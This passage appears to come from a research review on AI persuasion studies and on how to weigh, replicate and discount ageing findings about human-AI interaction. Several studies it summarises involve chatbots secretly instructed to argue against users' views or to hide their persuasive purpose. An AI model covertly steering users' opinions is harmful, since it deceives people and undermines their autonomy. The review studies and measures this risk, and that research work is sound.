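In all of these experiments, researchers arranged the persuasive conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that had to wait for an opportunity to persuade. They built an assistant with web search and voice features, and registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used it for four weeks. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups for another eight weeks. One group's assistant was secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of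 universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The others had an ordinary assistant. At the end, some of the people with the ordinary assistant had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert argument shifted answers by about 1 percentage point (95% interval -1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation shifted them by about 21 points (16.9 to 24.9).

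One reason for the gap is that the covert chatbot seldom had an opening to bring up basic income. Four in ten people in its group never saw it mention the topic, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. This explains only part of the gap, since the estimated effect was just 0.068 standard deviations even among people who received at least one covert argument because of the secret instructions. The arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation on basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose usual topics gave the chatbot more openings received over twice as many arguments as those with few openings, but they were no more persuaded.

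The experiment is good evidence that a company could not easily shift opinion on such a policy just by adding a discreet instruction. A company could go further by training a model to persuade or having it raise the subject more often, but users might then notice. Even the discreet instruction made people slightly more likely to say the assistant was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

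Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, also found that a model's instructions affect how much it persuades people. In three-minute conversations about subjects such as gun control and taxes, models told to argue for one side moved people about ten points further than models that simply discussed the subject. The models that simply discussed it had no detectable effect, even though the researchers had chosen ones that leaned to one side.

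### How long a changed opinion lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked their participants about the same policies again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 people who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

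If the AI's effect had shrunk at a constant rate, it would have halved about every 3.6 months, but opinions may well revert faster at first. In another test by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot that presented social media favourably moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained after three weeks. At that rate, the effect would halve about every four weeks. This is only weak evidence of a faster early decline, because the two tests used different topics and the three-week drop is imprecise. The speed of the decline matters to campaigners because an effect that mostly disappears within ten months could still decide a vote held the day after the conversation.

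Persuasion can also weaken people's confidence without reversing their opinion. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes conversations in which an AI tried to make people more or less sure of their views on subjects such as housing and immigration. The AI could make them less confident for up to 21 days, but the study found no evidence that it could make them more confident.

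Some effects are much briefer. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 American adults gave written advice on three real dilemmas and filled in a questionnaire about their values after each one. Some discussed the second dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while a control group read a fixed AI-written list of considerations. The researchers had instructed the chatbots not to recommend anything or argue for any value, but people who talked with one gave more weight to personal interests, such as achievement, relative to social ones. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 scale points (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) compared with the control group.

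After the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference was close to zero. Because it faded within one task, the shift seems to have been in what people had in mind rather than in what they care about. It could still affect a decision made right after talking to a chatbot. The fading isn't evidence that people learn to resist AI, because a person could return to their usual values after every conversation and be just as easy to influence in the next one.

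### Does experience make people harder to persuade?

The people who had the open conversation about basic income had already used the researchers' assistant for twelve weeks, and for the last eight they had been paid to hold at least ten conversations a week. One conversation still moved their views by 21 points, so regular use of a chatbot does not make people immune to persuasion by one.

Previous experience with AI may still make people somewhat more resistant to persuasion. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues tested their two models on people recruited through Prolific and found effects of 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations, well above the 0.36 in the main experiment. But the Prolific participants were different people in a different kind of study, and many had probably used chatbots too.

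The experiment also cannot show whether repeated persuasion builds resistance, because the group that received covert arguments for eight weeks ended with a chat about autumn rather than an open attempt to persuade them. A direct test would have given half of this group the persuasive conversation and compared them with people who'd had the ordinary assistant.

Other researchers have compared people by how much they already knew about AI. Aldahoul and colleagues found no sign, among 1,523 participants, that familiarity with language models changed how much people were persuaded. In the basic income experiment, the covert effect was larger among the heaviest users of the platform and among people who had used AI moderately before the study, although most differences between groups could have been due to chance. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) gave 407 people a fictional scenario in which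 an AI assistant argued against expert recommendations. Participants who rated their AI literacy higher relied on the assistant more but did not trust it more.

None of these comparisons suggests that familiarity protects people from persuasion, but they can easily miss a moderate difference. If an experiment estimates an overall effect with a standard error of s, the difference between the effects in two equal halves of the sample has a standard error of about 2s. For the open conversation about basic income, s was 0.027, so the confidence interval for the difference between experienced and inexperienced users would extend about 0.11 in each direction, and experience could reduce persuasion by a quarter without the study detecting it.

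The evidence is clearer that people learn to resist a particular persuader. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, people followed Claude's arguments about 13 percentage points more often than a human's on the first question, but this lead shrank by about one point with each further question. DeepSeek also became less persuasive, while humans stayed equally persuasive throughout. The decline came mainly from questions on which the AI argued for the wrong answer. After staying confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, people followed Claude's arguments 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference.

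The quiz takers could learn this because they already knew some of the answers. Political conversations seldom provide such a check. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and people's sense that the persuader had made things up. Someone could have many such conversations without discovering which claims were wrong. Experience with AI may therefore protect people more on subjects they know well than on obscure policies, where persuasion is easiest.

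The closest thing to a later repeat is Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026). In July 2026, they reused the most effective instructions from a British experiment published in 2025, along with 60 of the policies on which AI had been especially persuasive. The original effects on those policies ranged from 10.1 to 21.3 points. The newer chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.6, moved opinion by 12.6 points on average.

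The new figure is near the bottom of the old range, but this does not establish that people have become more resistant. The researchers had picked policies with especially large effects, and such estimates tend to shrink when anyone repeats the study. The new figure is also a simple before-and-after change, while the old ones are adjusted estimates. The model had changed too, and a more persuasive system could have hidden some growth in resistance. Running the 2025 models again on new participants would distinguish between these explanations, if the companies still offer those models.

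### Labels and warnings

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people are less persuaded by a message when they are told an AI wrote it. Participants read AI-written messages about public policies, with a label naming an AI as the author, a label naming a human, or no label. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although 94.6% of the people who saw one believed it.

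Some older studies did find a penalty. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments with an AI label to be significantly less persuasive than identical ones with a human label. In another, people disliked vaccine messages written by GPT-3 when they thought the messages came from an AI rather than a health authority. These older studies asked what people thought of the message or its source, while the newer one measured whether their opinions changed, so the different results don't necessarily mean that the penalty has disappeared as people have got used to AI. As with medical advice, people can rate something lower because of its label without being any less influenced by it.

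Labeling a message as coming from an AI could even help the persuader. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports experiments in which people were more open to opposing arguments, and less hostile to the other side, when they believed the messenger was an AI.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the kind of notice that Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires for chatbots. Opinions moved by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 with a prominent one, and the study ruled out a difference of more than about two points in either direction. Even without a label, 98% to 99% of people said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of them falsely remembered seeing a label. The result from Gallegos and colleagues suggests that a label wouldn't have more effect on people who didn't already know, because people who believed a human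 had written the message were persuaded about as much as the rest.

Telling people what the chatbot was trying to do worked much better. A third group saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, which included the position to argue for and an order to hide its purpose. Their opinions moved by only 6.3 points. They also mentally argued back more and were more willing to support penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot.

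A less specific warning can work too. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that companies or other people can instruct language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, using GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.5, warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48% (interval 37% to 59%), or about two points on a 100-point scale. Also telling participants which side the model would take added no clear benefit. The warnings did not significantly reduce trust in AI in general. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found a smaller reduction, 28%, when people read short messages implying that ChatGPT favoured the opposing party.

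Warnings did not clearly help shoppers resist AI persuasion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), a chatbot promoted certain products in an online shop. It succeeded about 61% of the time without a warning and 55.5% of the time when people had read a warning and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted item. This difference could be due to chance. People often see such labels on shopping sites and may have learned to ignore them.

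Warnings about political chatbots could lose their effect in the same way. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say that people may get used to the disclosure. Their participants saw it in only one conversation, first on a page they couldn't leave for ten seconds and then in reminders above and below the chat throughout. A regulator that requires these warnings should therefore expect the 48% reduction to be out of date before long, and should test the warning again on people who have already seen it many times. A warning might also do more in everyday life than these experiments could show, because people could close the chat.

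### Persuasion in company safety frameworks

AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and how they will respond if a model has them. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, included persuasion among its four main risk categories and used human-written content as one benchmark. In OpenAI's August 2024 assessment of GPT-4o, the model's text was no more persuasive than professional writing overall, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI rated the model's persuasion risk just inside the "medium" category.

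In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories that its Preparedness Framework tracks and left it to other rules, such as restrictions on political campaigning. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, which covers models that people could misuse to substantially and systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

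A comparison with human writers can go out of date within a couple of years. The 2024 assessment of GPT-4o was fair for that model at the time, but by 2026 the leading models were out-persuading professional canvassers and champion debaters in text. A company that relied on the older result would underestimate what its models can do in a conversation, but relying only on the newer one could lead it to overestimate their influence in ordinary use, where the covert chatbot moved opinion by about a point. A useful threshold would specify which humans the model has to beat, how long after the conversation the company measures the effect, and how often users are likely to have such a conversation.

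## What a study should record, and how to test it again

Researchers may never resolve some disagreements between older and newer studies of AI, because nobody recorded how much the participants had used AI or exactly which system they saw. These details take minutes to record during a study but can be impossible to recover a few years later.

Even a team with all the original materials can struggle to repeat an experiment. *On the Difficulty of Replicating Human Subjects Studies in Software Engineering* (Lung, Aranda and colleagues, 2008) describes repeating a British study in which a short test seemed to predict who would do well in an introductory programming course. The team had the test and exchanged over a dozen emails with the original researchers. But ethics rules in Toronto kept instructors from endorsing the study, and the team could not reach students until lectures had begun.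 The original researchers had timed their participants, which the team forgot to do. The team concluded that they would have learned more from a new experiment.

One recommendation is to decide, for each difference from the original study, whether to replicate the old condition, control for the difference or just note it. Researchers repeating a study of AI advice could replicate the original instructions word for word, control for the change in AI system by randomly assigning people to the old or a new one, and note that a chatbot scandal was in the news that week.

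### A record for each study

The example below is for an invented study. A chatbot gives each participant one piece of wrong advice about a rental contract, and the researchers count how many follow it.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Fieldwork dates | 2 to 20 March 2026 |
| System | Full model name with version number; developer's API; temperature 0; no memory or web search |
| Interface | Plain text window; one question and one answer; no links to sources |
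| Previous use | Zero to two days of chatbot use in the past four weeks for every participant, from a survey before the task |
| Recruitment pool | Adults in Britain on a paid online panel; advertised as a study about renting |
| What participants were told | That the answer came from an AI and might contain mistakes |
| Result | 160 of 400 people (40%) followed the wrong advice |
| What would overturn it | Links to the relevant law beside each answer, or users who have often caught chatbots making legal errors; either should reduce the 40% |

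*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording the exact model, the date of access and the version of the API (the connection through which other software uses the model), because a provider may change how a model behaves without changing its name. A model can also change partway through a trial. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run trials of how AI affects people's performance, and classed such changes as a problem specific to language models. One remedy is to use a fixed version throughout the trial.

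*GUIDE-LLM* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) is a good checklist for documenting the AI system in behavioural studies that use language models. Its 14 core items include the exact prompts, the settings and whether the model could remember earlier conversations. None covers how much the participants had used AI before, so later readers of a study that meets every item may still be unable to tell whether its participants were beginners.

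*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends measuring participants' previous use of AI tools, their AI literacy and their attitudes before randomly assigning them to groups, and time-stamping the answers. The order matters because someone who has just watched a chatbot fail may describe their experience or attitudes differently.

What people use AI for can matter more than how often they use it, as it seemed to in the detection studies. A better survey would name specific products and ask when people began using them, how often they use them and for what. Yun and colleagues also suggest recording what participants think "AI" means, since one person may think of Siri and another of a coding assistant. They call a study with this information an "empirical timestamp", and recommend stating which generation of AI the cited studies examined.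 A 2026 paper can report its fieldwork dates carefully and still base its predictions on experiments with GPT-2.

The last entry in the record states what would overturn the result, and it takes the most thought. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to say when others should not extrapolate from a finding. Researchers should also say which way they expect the result to move. If they wait until a replication fails, they can attribute the failure to any difference between the two studies. Gergen made this complaint about conditions added after the fact.

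A literature review can also consider which findings are likely to last as AI advances. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (Baines, Dalal and colleagues, 2024) covers 120 articles on AI advice, selected from 755, and includes "informed speculation about the durability" of their findings. People ask for advice more often when they consider the adviser competent, whether it is a human or an AI, and this finding looks relatively durable because better technology gives them little reason to stop. The review also reports that people may consider humans better at judging emotions and AI better at technical tasks. That could change within a few years if people find chatbots perceptive about their feelings.

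*Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, a 2026 near-replication, includes a checklist intended partly to make new chatbot studies easier to replicate. Researchers who repeat a study are well placed to write such a list, because they discover which details the original paper left out.

### Crossing old and new systems with inexperienced and experienced people

Suppose researchers repeat the rental study in 2030. By then most people use chatbots nearly every day, so the researchers recruit experienced users and give them a current system. This time 56% follow the wrong advice, up from 40%. The increase could come from the change in participants, the change in system, or both.

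To find out, the researchers can recruit inexperienced and experienced people and randomly assign half of each group to the 2026 system, which they have kept unchanged, and half to the 2030 system. The table shows the share who follow the wrong advice.

| | Inexperienced people | Experienced people |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 system | 40% | 30% |
| 2030 system | 50% | 56% |

With the 2026 system, experienced people follow the wrong advice 10 points less often than inexperienced people do. Among inexperienced people, the 2030 system increases the share by 10 points. If these two effects simply added up, experienced people using the 2030 system would follow it 40 − 10 + 10 = 40% of the time. The actual figure is 56%, so the remaining 16 points come from the combination of experienced people and the newer system. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, and calculate it as the effect of experience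 with one system minus its effect with the other:

(56 − 50) − (30 − 40) = 6 + 10 = 16 points

One possible explanation is that experienced people have learned to recognise the clumsy mistakes of older chatbots, but have stopped checking newer ones' answers because so many have been good.

Experience reduces the share by 10 points with one system and increases it by 6 with the other. A report that gave only the average, −2 points, would suggest that experience hardly matters. An employer who tested staff on the 2026 system would conclude that experienced users are the best checkers, when they are the worst with the system the company uses.

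The crossed design also helps with the problem that first estimates tend to be too high, because researchers measure the old and new systems at the same time and by the same method. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half the size of the originals. Comparing a new result only with the old published number will therefore almost always seem to show decay.

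Randomly assigning participants to systems makes the comparison between systems trustworthy, but differences between experienced and inexperienced users may have causes other than experience. Experienced users may be younger, for example, or may have been more trusting to begin with. Researchers could randomly assign some inexperienced people to a month of practice and compare them with the rest, although the results would be weak evidence about the effects of several years of use.

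The design needs many participants. With 100 people in each of the four groups, the 95% interval for the 16-point interaction runs from about −3 to 35, so the data would be consistent with no interaction. With 400 per group, it runs from about 6 to 26. Researchers need about four times as many people to measure an interaction as precisely as an average effect. The trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed in their interviews had a median of 110 participants. Splitting 110 people across four groups would give an interval of about ±36 points.

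If researchers repeat the whole study in 2033 and add a third system, they can check whether the results for the 2026 system have changed. Any change larger than chance would produce must come from the participants or their surroundings, because the system is the same. Yun and colleagues argue that researchers should plan from the start to repeat studies of people's relationships with AI periodically, both to track how the experience changes and to check whether the first result was reliable.

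### Retired models and unusual beginners

Companies withdraw old models, so the version a study used may be unavailable when someone wants to repeat the study. Researchers can avoid this by using a model with downloadable weights and keeping a copy, along with the software needed to run it. But many people use chatbots whose weights are not public, and findings about a downloadable model may not apply to those chatbots.

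Saved answers are a cheaper solution. They work well for the rental study, in which each person reads one answer, and for tests of whether people can recognise AI writing or portraits. They do not work for a conversation, because each reply depends on what the user has just written. Saved answers can also go out of date. If the law on rental deposits changes, an answer that was wrong in 2026 may be right in 2030, and the researchers would then count accepting it as a mistake.

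Finding comparable inexperienced people for a later study is harder than saving the model. Suppose three quarters of non-users in 2026 haven't tried a chatbot yet, and 45% of them follow the wrong advice. The other quarter avoid AI on principle, and 25% of them follow the wrong advice. The average for non-users is 0.75 × 45% + 0.25 × 25% = 40%. If everyone in the larger group has started using chatbots by 2033, only the objectors remain, and the figure for non-users falls to 25% even though the objectors behave as they did in 2026.

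A researcher who did not know this would conclude that non-users had become more careful. The comparison with experienced people would also be misleading. If 30% of experienced people still followed the 2026 system's wrong advice, experience would seem to raise the error rate by 5 points, when in 2030 it seemed to lower it by 10.

Asking non-users why they don't use AI would reveal part of the problem. Researchers can also compare people with different amounts of experience instead of looking for people with none, since occasional users will probably remain easier to find. Testing many inexperienced people now and publishing each person's results would be even better, because no later study can recreate that data.

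### Old questions, new models

Researchers can sometimes test a different AI system without recruiting participants. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) took 2,000 questions that people had asked GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 through WildChat, a free service whose users agreed to share their chats. They had four newer models answer the same questions, two from OpenAI (GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6). An AI-based procedure, in which Claude Opus 4.6 made the final judgement, then labelled each exchange as a success or a failure.

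The failure rate fell from 41.7% with the original answers to under 10% with the newer models. The questions were identical, so the improvement cannot have come from users getting better at asking them. But some problems became more common. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave people more than they needed in 27.9% of its answers, compared with 17.2% of the original answers.

The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. Claude Opus 4.6 was much more capable than the 2023 models, so it could easily spot their mistakes. It may have missed more of its own mistakes and those of equally capable models, which would make the improvement look larger than it was.

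Potts and Sudhof also report that most of the remaining failures are "invisible", meaning that the user gives no sign that anything went wrong. This is weak evidence about today's users, because each exchange consisted of one question and one answer, so the user had no chance to complain. In their larger sample of 100,000 original conversations, 79% of failures were invisible, but the share fell to 50% in conversations where the user wrote more than once.

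Within the crossed design, the study compares the old and new systems for one group of people, the WildChat users of 2023 and 2024. Potts and Sudhof acknowledge that it does not account for how users have changed since. People may now ask harder questions because they expect more, which could put the failure rate in everyday use well above 10%. Researchers could test this by giving current users' questions to both the old and the new models. They would still need participants to find out whether people believe the wrong answers.

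### When to test again

The simplest rule is to repeat a study on a fixed schedule, which can reveal gradual changes that nobody has noticed. The right interval depends on how much money and staff time the study takes. METR (2026) published lessons from a trial in which 153 beginners attempted biology laboratory tasks over eight weeks, some with AI and some with only the internet. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year. AI companies released four leading models while it was running.

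Repeating such a trial for every release is impractical. The post proposes in-depth trials about twice a year, with quicker automated tests of each model in between. This makes sense only if a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after releasing it, and if the risk in the meantime is tolerable. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model costs relatively little once participants have been recruited. If decision-makers needed continuous evidence, researchers could keep recruiting new participants and have them use each new model as it came out.

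An online study like the rental one is far cheaper, so researchers could reasonably repeat it after each major release. They would need to define "major", or companies and researchers will argue about which releases count. They could give each new model the old questions first, as Potts and Sudhof did, and recruit people only if its answers differ from the old ones by more than a set amount. This would miss changes in how people respond to identical answers, so it cannot replace the fixed schedule.

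Familiarity can change without any release at all. To set a trigger for it, researchers can use the gap between experienced and inexperienced people:

rise in the share of experienced people that triggers a test = largest tolerable error ÷ gap between the groups

In the rental example, the gap with the 2026 system is 10 points. If a regulator can tolerate an error of 3 points, a new test is due when the share of the public with experience has risen by 3 ÷ 10, or 30 percentage points. Researchers could correct for a rise of this size by reweighting the old result, but only if each group still behaves as it did. A new test would check that assumption, and should also take place before inexperienced people become too rare to recruit.

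These triggers work best together, with a new test whenever any one of them occurs. Someone also has to be responsible for acting on them. A researcher on a two-year contract may have no means of carrying out a plan for 2030, so a funder or regulator that wants the later tests has to pay for them.

### Keeping a meta-analysis up to date

To keep a living meta-analysis current, its team searches for new studies at regular intervals, calculates each effect size in the same way, records the same features of each study and recalculates the results. In a common method, the average is

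average effect = Σ(wᵢ × dᵢ) ÷ Σwᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 ÷ (sᵢ² + τ²),

where dᵢ is the effect in study i, sᵢ is its standard error and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across studies. In research on algorithm aversion, τ is about 0.5, which makes the weights surprisingly equal. A study with 350 people per group has a weight of about 3.9 and one with 50 per group about 3.4. A single large new study therefore barely moves the average, however well its authors ran it.

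Zehnle and colleagues have put their dataset, analysis code and interactive charts in a public repository. Other researchers can submit new effect sizes through a form, raise questions about the methods or propose changes to the code. Anyone who disagrees with a decision, such as how the team classified a robot adviser, can change it and check whether the conclusion still holds.

Even a regularly updated average can mostly reflect older studies. Suppose researchers add 100 new effect sizes averaging zero to the 440 in the dataset, whose average is −0.21. If all are weighted equally, the new average is 440 × (−0.21) ÷ 540, or −0.17. The overall figure has hardly changed, even though the new results show no aversion on average. A living meta-analysis should therefore also publish a separate estimate for recent years, based on when researchers collected the data rather than when journals published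 it.

Researchers can combine studies to test whether a finding changes with familiarity only if the original studies report enough data. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that each study publish the average, standard deviation and number of people for every group, and share anonymised data on individuals. The individual data are especially useful for studying familiarity, because researchers could compare experienced and inexperienced people within each study, where everyone used the same system in the same month, and then pool those comparisons.

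To stay up to date, a meta-analysis with a submission form still needs someone to search for other studies, because researchers with a striking result have more reason to fill in the form than those who found nothing. Someone also has to check the entries and publish dated versions, so that a regulator who cites the average can say which version it came from. The repository's page still describes the 2025 article as forthcoming and has "xx" in place of the volume and page numbers. This is weak evidence about the quality of the data, but such details go out of date when nobody is responsible for updating a project.

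## How much weight an old result deserves

Regulators and developers who need a finding often have only an old one. A reasonable compromise is to keep the old estimate but treat it as less precise with each passing year, because using it as if it were new overstates what is known and discarding it wastes evidence.

### A discount for age

Suppose an experiment estimated an effect with a standard error of s, and the true effect has wandered since then. Each year's change is as likely to be up as down and does not depend on earlier changes. The drift variance, v, is the variance of one year's change, so over a years the true effect moves by an amount with variance v·a. The old estimate now differs from today's effect because of both sampling error and drift. These are unrelated, so their variances add:

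variance of the old estimate as evidence about today = s² + v·a

Statisticians who combine estimates usually weight each one by 1 ÷ variance. The share of its original weight that the old estimate keeps is therefore

remaining weight = s² ÷ (s² + v·a),

which reaches one half when a = s² ÷ v.

If v = 0.0025, the effect typically moves by 0.05 standard deviations a year. A study with 5,000 people per group has a standard error of about 0.02. Three years later, the variance of its estimate as evidence about the current effect is 0.0004 + 0.0075 = 0.0079, which gives a standard error of 0.089. The study keeps about 5% of its original weight, so a new study with roughly a twentieth of the participants would be equally informative.

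| People per group in the original study | Time until it loses half its weight | New study worth the same after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16 years | 42 per group |
| 350 | 2.3 years | 151 per group |
| 5,000 | 2 months | 253 per group |
| Unlimited | immediately | 267 per group |

If the effect drifts this fast, a three-year-old study is worth no more than a new one with 267 people per group, however large its sample. A larger study is still better than a smaller one of the same age, but a funder who can afford 5,000 people per group would do better to spread them over several years.

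The same limit applies to a meta-analysis. Averaging ten 2023 studies of the same effect reduces sampling error, but it doesn't correct for changes in the effect since then, because all ten studies predate those changes.

The discount matters most when old and new results disagree. Suppose the large study found d = -0.20, and three years later a study with 253 people per group finds -0.05. Ordinary pooling gives -0.19. With the discount, the two studies get equal weight and the average is -0.125.

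### Estimating the drift variance

Researchers can estimate v by repeating studies. If two studies of the same effect, a years apart, gave estimates x₁ and x₂ with standard errors s₁ and s₂, then

v ≈ ((x₂ − x₁)² − s₁² − s₂²) ÷ a.

Subtracting the squared standard errors removes the part of the difference that chance would produce even if nothing had changed.

The figures from Zehnle and colleagues on algorithm aversion give a rough estimate of v. Average aversion fell by 0.30 after 2019, with a standard error of about 0.09. Over roughly five years, that gives v ≈ 0.016. The change over the previous five years was only 0.05, which could easily be chance, so it suggests a v of zero. The two estimates average about 0.008, three times the value in the example. This is probably too high for any single experiment, because the studies in each period also differed in their tasks and methods.

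One pair of studies gives very little information about v. Even with no sampling error, an estimate from one pair could easily be close to zero or five times too high. With ten independent pairs, the estimate would usually fall between a third of the true value and twice the true value. Few findings about AI have been closely repeated even once, so researchers will have to pool pairs from studies of similar effects, such as all studies of AI labels. Data scientists have an easier time with what they call concept drift because, as Munger notes, they can directly measure how fast a model trained on one period's data loses accuracy on later data.

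### When the direction of change is known

If an effect is moving steadily in one direction, the old estimate needs correcting as well as discounting. With a trend of b per year, the best guess for today is the old estimate plus b·a, where a is the estimate's age in years. Uncertainty about the trend adds a²·s_b² to the variance, where s_b is the standard error of b. Li and colleagues estimated that aversion to AI shrinks by 0.020 a year, with a standard error of 0.009. A five-year-old estimate of -0.20 would become -0.10, and the correction would add 0.002 to its variance. Because the added variance grows with the square of the age, extrapolating a short trend over decades is risky even if the trend stays linear.

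The best measurement of such a trend comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers to their prompt and vote for the better one, a tie or "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions did not change. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%.

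Voters seem to have become harder to please. Chen and colleagues tracked the same voters over time and found that the share rose by 1.90 points a month, although they could identify voters only by network address. Voters who joined later were also harsher in their first vote, so people evidently brought higher standards from elsewhere. Harder prompts could explain part of the rise, but the share still rose by 1.30 points a month for easy English prompts.

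Choices between the two answers changed much less. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, and it probably changed by no more than two percentage points in either direction over about seven months. That share had fallen by several points during 2023, when there were far fewer votes, so choices between answers are not perfectly stable either.

A satisfaction rating from 2023 needs a substantial correction before it is compared with one from 2024, while a preference between two fixed answers needs much less. The correction can be estimated from data. Chen and colleagues estimated each month's change in harshness from pairs that did not include a given model, then subtracted it from that model's results. This reduced the average rise across 18 models from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Researchers could do the same with any survey or test that includes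 some stimuli that stay the same.

### The power prior

Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they reuse data from earlier trials. One of their tools is the *power prior*, a Bayesian method that raises the likelihood of the old data (how well each possible effect fits them) to a power α between 0 and 1. The old data count in full at α = 1 and are ignored at α = 0. At α = 0.5, a thousand old participants count as five hundred.

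For an estimate with a bell-shaped error, the power prior divides the variance s² by α. If α = s² ÷ (s² + v·a), the new variance is s² + v·a, so the discount for age is a power prior in which the study's age determines α.

*Power priors for replication studies* (Pawel, Aust and colleagues, 2022) gives a closely related formula, α = s² ÷ (s² + 2τ²), where τ² is the variance of true effects between studies. The formula doubles τ² because the old and new effects can each differ from the general average, whereas v·a already measures the difference between them.

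Researchers can also estimate α from a new study. Pawel and colleagues tried this with an experiment on whether people infer a researcher's opinions from the labels the researcher uses for others. The original study had 1,577 participants and found an effect of 0.21. Independent replications found 0.09, 0.21 and 0.44. For the replication that found 0.44, the most plausible α was about 0.05, which gives the original data little weight. But even for the replication that found 0.21, exactly matching the original, the 95% interval for α ran from 0.12 to 1. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) proves that, in general, estimating α this way can lead researchers to discard old data completely but never to accept them completely.

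A new study can therefore expose a serious conflict but can do little to confirm that an old result still holds. The age formula ignores conflict, but it works before anyone has repeated the study. It makes sense to start with the age formula and reduce the weight further if a repeat disagrees strongly. When there are several old studies, each can have its own α, as in methods that *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) reviews.

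Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derived the α that best predicts new data. For a simple average, this α is s² ÷ (s² + δ²), where δ is the actual difference between the old and new effects. Nobody knows δ in advance, but the expected value of its square is v·a. Reznik also shows that counting all the old participants at a reduced weight predicts better than keeping only some of them at full weight.

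### Objections to the discount

Change can be sudden, but the formula spreads it evenly over the years. A v of 0.0025 could describe small shifts every year, or equally an effect that usually stays the same but has a one-in-ten chance each year of a jump of typically 0.16. In the second case, an old result is usually still exactly right but occasionally badly wrong. Munger gives an extreme example from political science. Scholars spent decades learning to interpret the Soviet Union's secretive communications, and much of that expertise became useless after 1989.

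After an obviously important event, such as the release of ChatGPT, analysts can add several years' worth of drift at once. For changes that nobody noticed, they can use a *mixture prior*, which gives some probability to the possibility that the old study no longer applies. In *Mixture priors for replication studies* (2024), this method gave almost no weight to an original result when a replication conflicted with it, but used much of it when the two agreed.

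Another objection is that v is a guess. After three years, the large study in the example would count for as much as a new one with about 880 people per group if v were four times smaller, or 66 if v were four times larger. Even the higher figure is less than a fifth of the original 5,000, so the exact value of v matters less than recognizing that it isn't zero.

Reznik calculates that an α twice the ideal value makes predictions only slightly worse, and concludes that a rough estimate is enough. By the same formula, however, an α that is too large does more harm than one that is too small. With an α ten times too small, predictions assign, on average, about half as much probability to what actually happens as they would with the ideal α, and with one ten times too large, about a thirtieth as much. Someone unsure between two values of v should therefore choose the larger one.

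The most worrying objection to the discount is that people will use it to dismiss results they dislike. A company could call an embarrassing study "old" while still citing a favourable one from the same year. To prevent this, reviewers should set v for each type of finding before looking at the results, then apply it to every finding of that type.

Discounting an old result widens the interval around its estimate but does not move the estimate towards zero. If the large study had found d = -0.50, the interval three years later would be -0.67 to -0.33, which still shows a clear effect. If it had found -0.10, the interval would be -0.27 to 0.07, which includes zero. A claim that an effect has shrunk, rather than become less certain, needs evidence of a trend.

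### When to discount little and when heavily

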